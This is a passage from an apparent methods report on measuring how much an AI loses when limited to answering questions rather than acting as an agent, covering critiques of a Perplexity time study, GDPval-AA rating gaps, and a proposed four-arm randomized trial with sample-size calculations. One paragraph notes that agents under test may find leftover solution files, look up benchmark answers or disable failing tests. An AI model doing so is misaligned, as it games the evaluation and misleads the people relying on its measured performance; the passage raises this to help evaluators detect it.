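|---|---|---|
| Run a terminal command | 5 | Paste the command and run it |
| Write a new file | 15 | Paste the text and save it |
| Edit an existing file | 10 | Replace the old passage with the new one |
| Write and run a piece of code | 15 | Paste the code and run it |
| Complete a browser task of several steps | 10 | Follow the steps by hand |
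| Search the web or read a page | 0 | None |

Fifteen minutes is a reasonable time for writing a short file from scratch, but a Search user can ask for the file's contents. In a separate sample from the same study, 26% of Search queries asked for something new, such as code, a report or a design. The estimate therefore overstates the loss from the restriction, because it is calculated as if the answering system could only look things up.

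The agent's working habits also inflate the total. Agents run many small commands because each one takes almost no effort, whereas a person could run several as one script. If an agent tries a failing command 20 times, the method adds 100 minutes to the Search user's time.

Suppose the web shop's agent runs 12 commands, makes four edits and writes one new test file. The method would assign the Search user 12 × 5 + 4 × 10 + 15 = 115 minutes. In the earlier invented example of the same bug, the programmer spent 12 minutes relaying and carrying out the restricted system's answers, so by that standard the method's estimate is almost ten times too high.

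Some omissions instead make the estimate too low. The method includes no time for planning the work, writing the questions or reading Search's answers, and it assumes a skilled user. A beginner can easily spend more than five minutes on one command, like the student in the Copilot and OpenHands experiment who spent about eight minutes on installation. For people who can't do the work at all, even 269 minutes may be too low.

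Yang and colleagues also report that each extra tool call widens the agent's lead by 2.39 minutes. But they calculated the human time from the tool calls, so more calls would nearly always produce a bigger lead. Better evidence comes from a second set of estimates that doesn't use the log, in which the agent's lead also grows with the number of calls. That fits Branwen's prediction that agents have a larger advantage on harder tasks.

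### How far the saving could fall

If the human minutes are three times too high, the Search user needs about 90 minutes instead of 269, and the agent's time saving falls from 87% to 60%. If they are about seven and a half times too high, both routes take 36 minutes and the agent saves no time.

Yang and colleagues tested this assumption themselves, and they also tested the 10 minutes they allowed for the agent's user to write the request and review the result. They varied one assumption at a time. The time advantage survived a sevenfold overstatement of the Search user's minutes, or a 24-fold increase in the agent user's minutes. It is much less robust if both assumptions are wrong together:

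| Search user's minutes too high by a factor of | Saving if the agent's user needs 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 87% | 79% | 68% |
| 3 | 60% | 38% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | −4% | −60% |
| 7.5 | 0% | −56% | −140% |

Ten minutes is probably too short for many of these tasks. The average Computer session had 5.3 messages from the user, which leaves less than two minutes to write each one and read the response. In 38% of sessions, the agent also stopped to ask for something, most often approval. On GDPval, experts took about 27% as long to review a task as to do it. At that rate, reviewing a 269-minute task would take 73 minutes, and the agent would save 63% of the time instead of 87%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in which automation slowed people's work by 17.7% once the researchers counted the time spent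 checking it.

However, a Search user would also need to check the finished work, and Yang and colleagues include no time for that. If the agent user and the Search user each need an hour for requests and checking, and the estimate of the Search user's other time is three times too high, the saving is 43% rather than 4%. Longer checks reduce the agent's advantage mainly when the agent's work needs more checking than work a person has done with Search.

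### The second estimate, the interviews and the cost

To check their method, Yang and colleagues asked a language model to estimate how long a skilled professional with Search would need for each task. The estimates averaged 227 minutes, which gives a time saving of 84%. The model saw only the user's request, so the number of commands the agent ran couldn't inflate its estimates.

The two methods give similar averages but disagree about particular kinds of work. For programming, the method based on tool calls gives 596 minutes, while the language model's estimate is about 260. For science, the language model's estimate is about 40% higher than the other method's. The gap for programming suggests that counting an agent's commands overstates human time most where agents run the most commands.

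Like the first estimate, the second assumes that the person must carry out every step manually after getting Search's answers, because the language model's instructions specified this. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence about how long people would take if Search wrote the files for them.

Yang and colleagues also interviewed 25 active Computer users. Those who gave figures reported working 5 to more than 300 times as fast, with a median of about 25 times. One said the time needed to synthesize 1,000 pages fell from two weeks to 15 minutes. But the users were comparing Computer with whatever they did before, which wasn't necessarily Search. People can also misjudge such savings badly, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

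The strongest reply is Yang and colleagues' finding that the agent remains cheaper on average even if they overstated the Search user's minutes 16-fold. That user would have to finish all the manual work in less than about 20 minutes to match the agent's total cost. The agent's cost advantage survives a larger overstatement than its time advantage does because nobody is paid wages for its 26 minutes of machine time. When both routes take 36 minutes, the Search user works for all 36 and the agent's user for only 10. At $46 an hour, the study's wage for business tasks, the Search user's extra 26 minutes of work cost about $20, more than the $4 to $10 spent on the agent's models.

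This argument also depends on the agent's user needing only 10 minutes. If that user needs an hour, and the figure for the Search user's time is five times too high, then using the agent takes more labour (60 minutes against 54) and costs more at any wage.

### What else separates Search from Computer

Even if the human work were timed perfectly, this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the restriction, because Computer's models also cost 80 to 200 times as much to run as Search's. Search spent about 12 seconds on each response, which left little time for the long private reasoning that a question-answering system could use. The AISI experiments with default token budgets showed that extra computing can raise scores considerably even without tools for acting, so some of Computer's advantage may come from its extra computing.

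Search is a weak baseline for estimating what an AI loses when it may only answer questions, because it is a quick search assistant and the comparison should be with the best system that may only answer. Yang calls Search a conservative baseline because comparing Computer with people who had no AI would give an even larger gain, which is true if the question is how much agents help people in general.

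The choice of sessions introduces errors in both directions. Yang and colleagues kept only Computer sessions in which the agent did more than find and summarise information, which removed requests that Search might have handled just as well. They also required each session to have a nearly identical Search request, which removed the many jobs that people give only to agents. In a sample of 5,000 queries to each product, 23% of the Computer queries included a work activity that never appeared in the same users' Search queries. Yang and colleagues suspect that the gap is larger on such jobs, and it may well be.

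People may have sent Computer the same request they sent Search because they were trying out the new product, or because Search's answer was poor. If the second reason was common, the sample contains too many tasks on which Search does badly.

The time comparison assumes that both routes end in acceptable work. As a rough measure of quality, Yang and colleagues checked whether the user's next message showed dissatisfaction, for example by correcting the answer or asking again. They found signs of dissatisfaction after 10.8% of Computer's responses and 16.6% of Search's. But PPC Land points out that a user who doesn't notice a mistake in a polished report counts as satisfied. Neither system's failure rate is known, nor is the time people would spend fixing the work.

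Perplexity has a commercial interest in the result. It supplied all the data, three of the four researchers work there, and the study favours its newer agent over its older assistant. The researchers published the minutes they assumed and the points at which the agent's advantage disappears, so readers can redo the calculation. For the tasks in the sample, 87% probably overstates the time saved, but nobody can say by how much without observing people at work.

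### The same models as agents and as chatbots

Artificial Analysis avoids estimating human time by comparing only the finished work. It runs the 220 public GDPval tasks, which ask for products such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. The models work in the firm's agent scaffold, *Stirrup* (2025), which provides web search, browsing and code execution and summarises long transcripts. The firm compares two systems' work on the same task without revealing which system produced which, then converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

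If one system's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* also rated several chatbot subscriptions, according to a copy archived on 3 June 2026. Four of them used a model the firm had tested as an agent. The last column combines the leaderboard's error margins for the two ratings, assuming the errors are independent.

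| Model | Agent | Chatbot | Gap | Agent's expected win rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1452 | 1319 (Claude Pro) | 133 | 68% | 62–74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1227 | 1149 (ChatGPT Plus) | 78 | 61% | 54–67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1184 | 972 (Google AI Pro) | 212 | 77% | 72–82% |
| Grok 4 | 989 | 882 (SuperGrok) | 107 | 65% | 59–71% |

The agent leads in all four cases by more than the error margins. The percentages measure how often the judge prefers the agent's work, so a 68% win rate doesn't mean the agent completes 18% more tasks. Both spreadsheets might be usable, with one slightly better, or the chatbot's might be worthless. That difference would matter a great deal to an employer, but the ratings don't measure it.

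Matching Claude Pro to an older agent gives the gap in months. Claude Pro's rating of 1319 was almost the same as the 1317 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent, which came out in September 2025, two months before Claude Opus 4.5. Later progress gives a similar figure. Claude Opus 4.8, released six months after Opus 4.5, had a rating of 1890, so the best Claude agent gained about 73 points a month, and the 133-point gap is a little under two months of progress. The same calculation would be misleading for Grok 4. Even as an agent, it scored below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a lag measured from the chatbot's rating would include the weakness of the model itself.

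### Chatbot products are not restricted systems

The two ratings for each model may come from different settings. The GPT-5.1 agent used high reasoning, while the leaderboard describes the ChatGPT mode as "Extended Thinking", which may involve more or less reasoning. On the same leaderboard, the GPT-5.1 agent's rating fell by 227 points, from 1227 to 1000, with reasoning switched off. A moderate difference in reasoning could therefore account for the whole 78-point gap between the agent and ChatGPT.

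That explanation works less well for two of the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 33 points as an agent without reasoning, but its gap to the chatbot was 133. Gemini 3 Pro lost 17 points at its low setting, but its gap was 212. Most of the gap for these models probably comes from something else, such as the scaffold, the tools, or limits on the files the product can produce.

The chatbots also have tools. Artificial Analysis' *AIチャットボットの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison of chatbots, lists web, code, data and research tools for the current version of SuperGrok. This puts it in the middle of the earlier table of permissions, alongside systems that may search the web and run programs. A model that could return only text would probably do worse on tasks that require a spreadsheet or a slide deck. To the extent that the chatbots used their tools, the ratings understate what a model would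 lose if it could only answer questions.

Other differences could make the gap too large. Companies design chatbots for conversation, and their built-in instructions and usage limits may be poorly suited to long office tasks, whereas Stirrup lets a model keep working through many steps. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, a review of 2025, very roughly estimates that agents make 20 times as many model requests per use. The leaderboard's chatbot entries name the subscription and the thinking mode, but give no budget, time limit or number of messages. Without these details, readers can't reliably tell whether the four gaps overstate or understate what an AI loses when it may only answer questions.

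The firm's current documents don't settle the question. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current test as one in which agents complete tasks and deliver files. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models in Stirrup and no longer includes chatbots. It also fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, so subtracting a chatbot's June rating from a current agent's rating would be meaningless.

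A mid-June revision also replaced the single judge with a panel of three, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. A single judge model may favour work from its own family of models. This bias should matter less here than elsewhere on the leaderboard, because each gap compares a model with itself. A judge that gives too much credit for formatting could still favour the agent.

### The direction of each error

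Even when the sizes of the errors are unknown, a measured loss is an upper limit if every important error makes it too large, and a lower limit if every one makes it too small. The time saving in the Perplexity study is close to an upper limit for skilled users on the tasks it covers, but it is little evidence about jobs that people give only to agents. The GDPval-AA gaps are neither, because the chatbots' tools and their possibly smaller budgets bias the results in opposite directions.

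The measured gap is probably too small in both studies, because the Codeforces study used a perfect judge and the students in the Copilot and OpenHands study were inexperienced with agents.

Opposite errors may not cancel out, since one may be many times larger than the other. In the earlier invented example, changing only the task weights nearly quadrupled the loss. The table lists the main sources of error in such comparisons, their usual effect on the measured loss, and a correction for each.

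| Source of error | Measured loss | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted system gets a smaller token budget | Too large | Match the budgets and raise them until both scores level off |
| A token cap cuts off long agent runs | Too small | Set the cap by the longest tasks |
| A free, perfect judge picks from many answers | Usually too small | Use a selector that customers would have, and count its cost |
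| Experimenters tune the agent more carefully | Too large | Spend equal time and skill on tuning both systems |
| The restricted system reasons less than it could | Too large | Find the best reasoning setting for each system |
| The "chatbot" can search, run code or make files | Too small | List its tools and switch off those the policy forbids |
| The same weights stand in for a model trained only to answer | Either | Train a separate answer-only model |
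| Researchers convert agent actions into assumed human minutes | Usually too large | Time people as they carry out real answers |
| A person relays every step separately | Too large | Let the system send several steps at once where policy allows |
| The study ignores the labour of carrying out answers | Too small | Record people's minutes for each kind of work |
| Helpers in a laboratory reply immediately | Too small | Use waiting times from a real workplace |
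| The agent's user gets too little time for checking | Too large | Time the checks in both arms |
| Heavy users of agents refuse to work without them | Too small | Give everyone the same tasks, with better pay and shorter sessions |
| The sample leaves out jobs that people give only to agents | Usually too small | Add tasks from agent logs and from work done by hand |
| The sample includes only sessions in which the agent acted | Too large | Include requests that needed only an answer |
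| Builders keep only tasks that agents fail | Too small | Choose tasks before testing either system |
| The questions are easy for both systems | Too small | Add harder questions |
| The task weights come only from agent users | Usually too large | Calculate the loss with both groups' weights and report the range |
| Researchers count code written instead of software released | Usually too large | Count the results that people use |

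## A study design that would give a fair estimate

A researcher has to make most of these corrections before collecting any data. Take a developer that is deciding whether to sell its model to small software teams, such as the web shop's, only as a restricted system. The developer could accept its customers finishing 5% fewer of all their jobs than they would with an agent, but not 10% fewer. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, evaluators should settle why they are running a test before they choose anything else. Here the decision determines which people and jobs to study and how large a gap the study has to detect. (The figures for this study are invented.)

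### Permissions and tasks

The restricted system can reason privately at length but has no tools. When it works with a person, that person may also paste in results and ask again. The agent can read, edit and run a sealed copy of the shop's code but has no access to live orders. For each job, a programmer who takes no further part writes one question that includes the relevant code, and both systems receive the same text. When the restricted system works alone, a script applies the patch it returns.

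The International Network warns that models may find solution files left in the test environment, look up benchmark answers online or disable a failing test. Only the agent can do these things, so undetected cheating would make the measured loss too large. The researcher should use private code, delete any later fixes from the copy and read the agent's logs.

The researcher draws jobs at random within each type of work from a defined population, such as every request that 40 small web shops sent their programmers last year, excluding those likely to take more than two hours. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. This developer needs the second kind because customers will bring new jobs, so the margin of error has to account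 for the random choice of jobs. The study won't measure the gap on longer jobs, where it may be larger.

Both systems need tuning on jobs that aren't in the test. The International Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point, but says the absolute number matters more than the share. At 75%, a study with 230 test jobs would need another 690 for tuning, so a fixed set of about 50 is more practical.

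### Four arms

Each system attempts every job both alone and with a person. Suppose they finish these shares of the jobs:

| | Alone | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted system | 40% | 70% |
| Agent | 70% | 90% |
| Agent's lead in points | 30 | 20 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the restriction, which lowers performance by 30 points when the systems work alone and by 20 when each has a person's help. The developer's customers are programmers, so its decision depends mainly on the 20-point loss. Comparing across a row shows the effect of human help, which adds 30 points for the restricted system and 20 for the agent.

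The interaction is the difference between the two leads, here 10 points, so people make up for a third of what the restricted system loses, perhaps by running the tests it can't run. An interaction of zero would mean that human help adds the same number of points to both systems, and a negative one would mean that it adds more to the agent.

The interaction can change sign depending on the scale. On the odds scale, the agent's lead is 3.5-fold without people and about 3.9-fold with them, so people seem to widen the gap slightly. The researcher therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the data.

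A person using the restricted system and the agent working alone both score 70%, so comparing them hides a large loss from the restriction. Hao and colleagues made this kind of comparison between chat users and an unsupervised agent, so their results can't separate the effect of the restriction from that of human help.

The closest published design is probably *CentaurEval* (2025), which tested coding under four conditions, from people without AI to GitHub Copilot without people. After a short standard training session, each of its 45 participants did two tasks by hand and two with Copilot, in a fully balanced order. None of its conditions limited the AI to answering questions.

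### Budgets, people and random assignment

When working without people, each system attempts the jobs at three budgets, say $1, $10 and $100 per job, with separate runs for each. The researcher tells each side its budget in advance and, as METR also recommends, its scoring rule. The arms with people use only the $10 budget, because repeating them at every budget would cost too much. All four arms have a deadline of two calendar hours. The researcher should also recalculate the finishing times using waiting times from a real workplace.

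People work in pairs on blocks of eight jobs. One partner does jobs 1 to 4 with the restricted system and jobs 5 to 8 with the agent, and the other uses the agent for jobs 1 to 4 and the restricted system for jobs 5 to 8. Each job therefore gets one attempt in each human arm, and nobody sees the same job twice. If one partner is a better programmer, both arms benefit equally. A random draw decides which system a person uses first, and the partner starts with the other. Before the study begins, everyone gets the same amount of training on both systems.

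Assigning each person to one system for the whole study would be simpler. METR considered this for its own trials but expected that it would be less able to detect an effect and that even more people would decline to take part. The four-arm design may make people more willing to participate because nobody has to work without AI, though heavy users of agents may still dislike the restricted arm. For a similar reason, *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use two different AI systems.

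*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists 33 recommendations for studies that randomly assign people to use AI or not. Several apply directly:

- Measure people's skill and experience with AI first, and randomise within groups that are similar in both.
- Give both arms the same interface apart from the AI's abilities. Here that means the same editor and chat panel, with the agent's controls switched off in the restricted arm.
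- Record which tools people actually use, because someone in the restricted arm can easily open an agent of their own.
- Analyse people in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did.

The last rule preserves the random assignment, but the measured loss would be too small if people secretly used agents. The researcher should report how often this happened and repeat the analysis with only the people who followed the rules.

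The model must also stay the same throughout the study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run such studies and groups their difficulties into nine kinds. It rates only one as specific to language models, that the system people receive may change during the study. The researcher should use a fixed model version and record the provider and settings. People's expectations are harder to control, since participants can see which system they have.

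### Grading and registration

The work can be graded without telling graders which arm produced it. Hidden tests can check whether a patch fixes the bug, and two programmers with no other role in the study can review the rest in random order, with names and timestamps removed. Reviewers may still recognise an agent's work, because some developers in METR's second trial said their documentation and tests differed depending on whether they could use AI. Asking reviewers to guess the arm after each review would show how well the blinding worked. If an AI model does some of the grading, people should check a sample of its scores.

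Registration means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, which stops researchers from later choosing whichever comparison looks best. The International Network calls this best practice. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out that machine-learning conferences don't require it, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists registries and reporting rules that AI researchers can borrow from economics and medicine. The plan for this study should name the agent's lead with people as the main result and specify the scale, the task weights, the rules for excluding data and the largest loss the developer would accept.

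The researcher can also test the method on a comparison where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test by comparing two samples from the same model. In the study proposed here, the agent could attempt the jobs twice under the same conditions, with a different label for each set of attempts. If the analysis often finds a gap between the labels, something is wrong with the grading or the statistics.

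### How many jobs the study needs

The difference for each job is the agent's result minus the restricted system's, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It is 1 if only the agent succeeds, −1 if only the restricted system does, and 0 otherwise. If the two systems' results differ on 30% of jobs and the agent's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, then only the agent succeeds on 20% of jobs and only the restricted system succeeds on 10%. The variance of the differences is then 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.29.

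The standard guide to these calculations is by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who works at Anthropic. Miller's formula for the number of jobs gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.29 / 0.10² ≈ 228

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. The study therefore needs about 230 jobs. If the two arms had different jobs, with success rates of 50% and 60%, it would need about 385 jobs in each arm.

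Other assumptions change the number considerably:

| Aim or assumption | Jobs needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point gap, arms disagree on 30% of jobs | 230 |
| The same, but arms disagree on 40% | 305 |
| The same as the first row, with a 0.5% risk of a false finding | 390 |
| Detect a 10-point interaction | 455 |
| Show that the loss is below 5 points, if it is really zero | 940 |

Disagreement of 40% is quite possible in the human arms, because two different people attempt each job. A small pilot would give a better estimate. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the stricter 0.5% threshold for new claims about what AI causes, since the field is young and early errors can set bad precedents.

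The interaction figure assumes that both leads have a variance of 0.29 and that their errors are independent. It is four times what is needed to detect a 10-point lead averaged over both conditions, which matches the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines*. A study with 230 jobs should report the interaction, but failing to detect one would be weak evidence that it is zero.

The last row matters most to a developer hoping to find that the restriction does little harm to performance. With 230 jobs, a measured tie would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the restriction could still cause a loss of more than 5 points.

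Repeated runs reduce these numbers when the systems work alone. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.29 comes from differences between a system's runs on the same job. Averaging five runs per job cuts that part to 0.03, and the study then needs only about 135 jobs. A reduction like this is probably realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded the variation due to the choice of questions. The human arms don't get this reduction, because people can't forget a job and do it again.

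### Clustering by task and person

Results from the same person, or from repeated runs of the same job, tend to be alike, so five of them carry less information than five independent results. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, up to three times as large on one reading benchmark. Jobs from the same shop may also be related.

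*From SERPs to Agents* (2026) illustrates the risk. Eight people planned trips and did similar searches with an ordinary AI search system and with an agentic one. The average time was 310 seconds with the ordinary system and 245 with the agentic one. The statistical test has 23 degrees of freedom, which treats the results as 24 independent pairs, but eight people provide only eight. The study was a proof of concept for a software platform, and its very small p-value is weak evidence that agents save time.

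In the four-arm study, general differences in skill cancel within each pair of people, but some people will still benefit more from the agent than others will. If the eight differences in a block have an average correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, from 228 jobs to 308. That takes 39 pairs, or 78 people, who would work up to 1,248 hours in total. At $60 an hour, their wages would be about $75,000, not counting training. The sample would not be unusually large, since the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants.

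A mixed-effects model can analyse all four arms together by estimating a difficulty for each job and a skill level for each person. NIST found that such models often give narrower margins of error but need more assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking the model against Miller's formula, because the model assumes that related questions are equally alike in every group. Comparing every pair of arms would take six tests, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) can correct for the higher chance of a false finding.

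Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for margins of error gives poor estimates with fewer than a few hundred questions. The full sample here is near that limit, and a type of work with only 60 jobs is well below it. For a single type of work, it is safer to use an exact test on only the jobs where the arms' results differ.

### Ratios and unfinished runs

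The developer will also want to know how much more time its customers would spend per finished job, as a ratio. The margin of error around a ratio is lopsided, so adding and subtracting the same amount is wrong. One remedy is to calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale and convert it back. If the estimate is twice as many minutes and the standard error is 0.2 on the natural log scale, the 95% interval runs from 1.35 to 2.96 times as many.

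Resampling works for more complicated cases. The researcher draws pairs of people at random with replacement, keeping all their jobs, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these ratios is the confidence interval. If one arm finishes nothing in some of the samples, the ratio has no upper limit, and the researcher should report this.

Runs that reach the budget or the deadline count as failures, and their minutes and costs stay in the totals. Leaving these runs out can reverse the result. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, the restricted system finishes 50 easy ones in 20 minutes each. The agent finishes the same 50 in 15 minutes each, plus 30 hard ones in an hour each. The agent then averages about 32 minutes per finished job and the restricted system averages 20, even though the agent was faster on every job both finished. *Randomized Controlled Trials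 for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) compares times only among people who answered correctly on two of its four tasks, so it could have this problem. A better measure is the share of all jobs that each system has finished after 10 minutes, 20 minutes and so on.

If the provider's computers fail, however, the researcher should repeat the run, applying the same rule in every arm. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes, which made sense because they were measuring performance against tokens. In a study with a two-hour deadline, a model that thinks for 90 minutes has used most of its time, and the run should not be repeated for that reason.

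### Cheaper versions

A machine-only study drops both human arms. With 135 jobs, five runs of each, two systems and three budgets, it takes 4,050 runs. It measures how much worse the restricted system's patches are and how that gap changes with the budget. But it can't show how much of the loss people would make up for, or how long that would take them.

Simulated users can fill part of this gap. A second model plays the programmer, applies each patch and reports what happened. This shows whether feedback helps the restricted system and how many rounds it needs. But a simulated programmer doesn't take breaks, and probably won't overlook an unlabelled button as Hao and colleagues' participants did, so the researcher would have to use real people's times for each step.

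A study can use a few real sessions to correct the results from many simulated ones. The method comes from *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* by Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), who studied 36,000 sessions with a coding agent. Users had rated only about 5% of the sessions, so the team trained a model to predict the missing ratings, measured its average error on the rated sessions and corrected the overall result for that error. This narrowed the margins of error by almost 40% on average, about as much as having 2.8 times as many ratings. For a restricted system, simulated users could attempt every job and real people could attempt a random sample of the same jobs. The gain in precision would depend on how closely the simulated sessions match what real people do.

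Reanalysing existing logs is the cheapest option and covers real work. But unless the company assigned the two systems at random, each system will have different users and jobs. Logs also rarely show what people did with an answer, as in the Perplexity study. Ratings are an imperfect substitute for checking the work. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, but users preferred Claude on four of seven kinds of task.

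A developer with little money could run the machine-only study first. If the restricted system does nearly as well without a person's help, a smaller human study may be enough to measure the extra labour. If it does much worse, the human arms are worth paying for, because they show how much of that loss customers would experience.

### What to report

The main result should fit in one sentence that names the population, the comparison and the uncertainty. For example: on jobs of up to two hours from small web shops, programmers with the restricted system finished 10 percentage points fewer than programmers with the agent (95% interval 3 to 17). The full report should also contain:

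- the decision, the registered plan and any departures from it
- the permissions in each arm, with the model version, provider and reasoning settings
- score curves for both systems working alone, marked where a score was still rising at the largest budget
- the budgets and the deadline, with the number of runs that reached each limit
- people's minutes for specifying, relaying, executing, checking and repairing, with waiting and watching listed separately
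- results for each type of task, with the number of jobs and the weights, so that readers can apply their own
- the estimated loss under each accounting rule: ignoring people, pricing their hours, fixing their hours and leaving out oversight
- the number of people who declined, dropped out or used a tool from the other arm
- complete logs of the systems and of any AI graders, with private code removed
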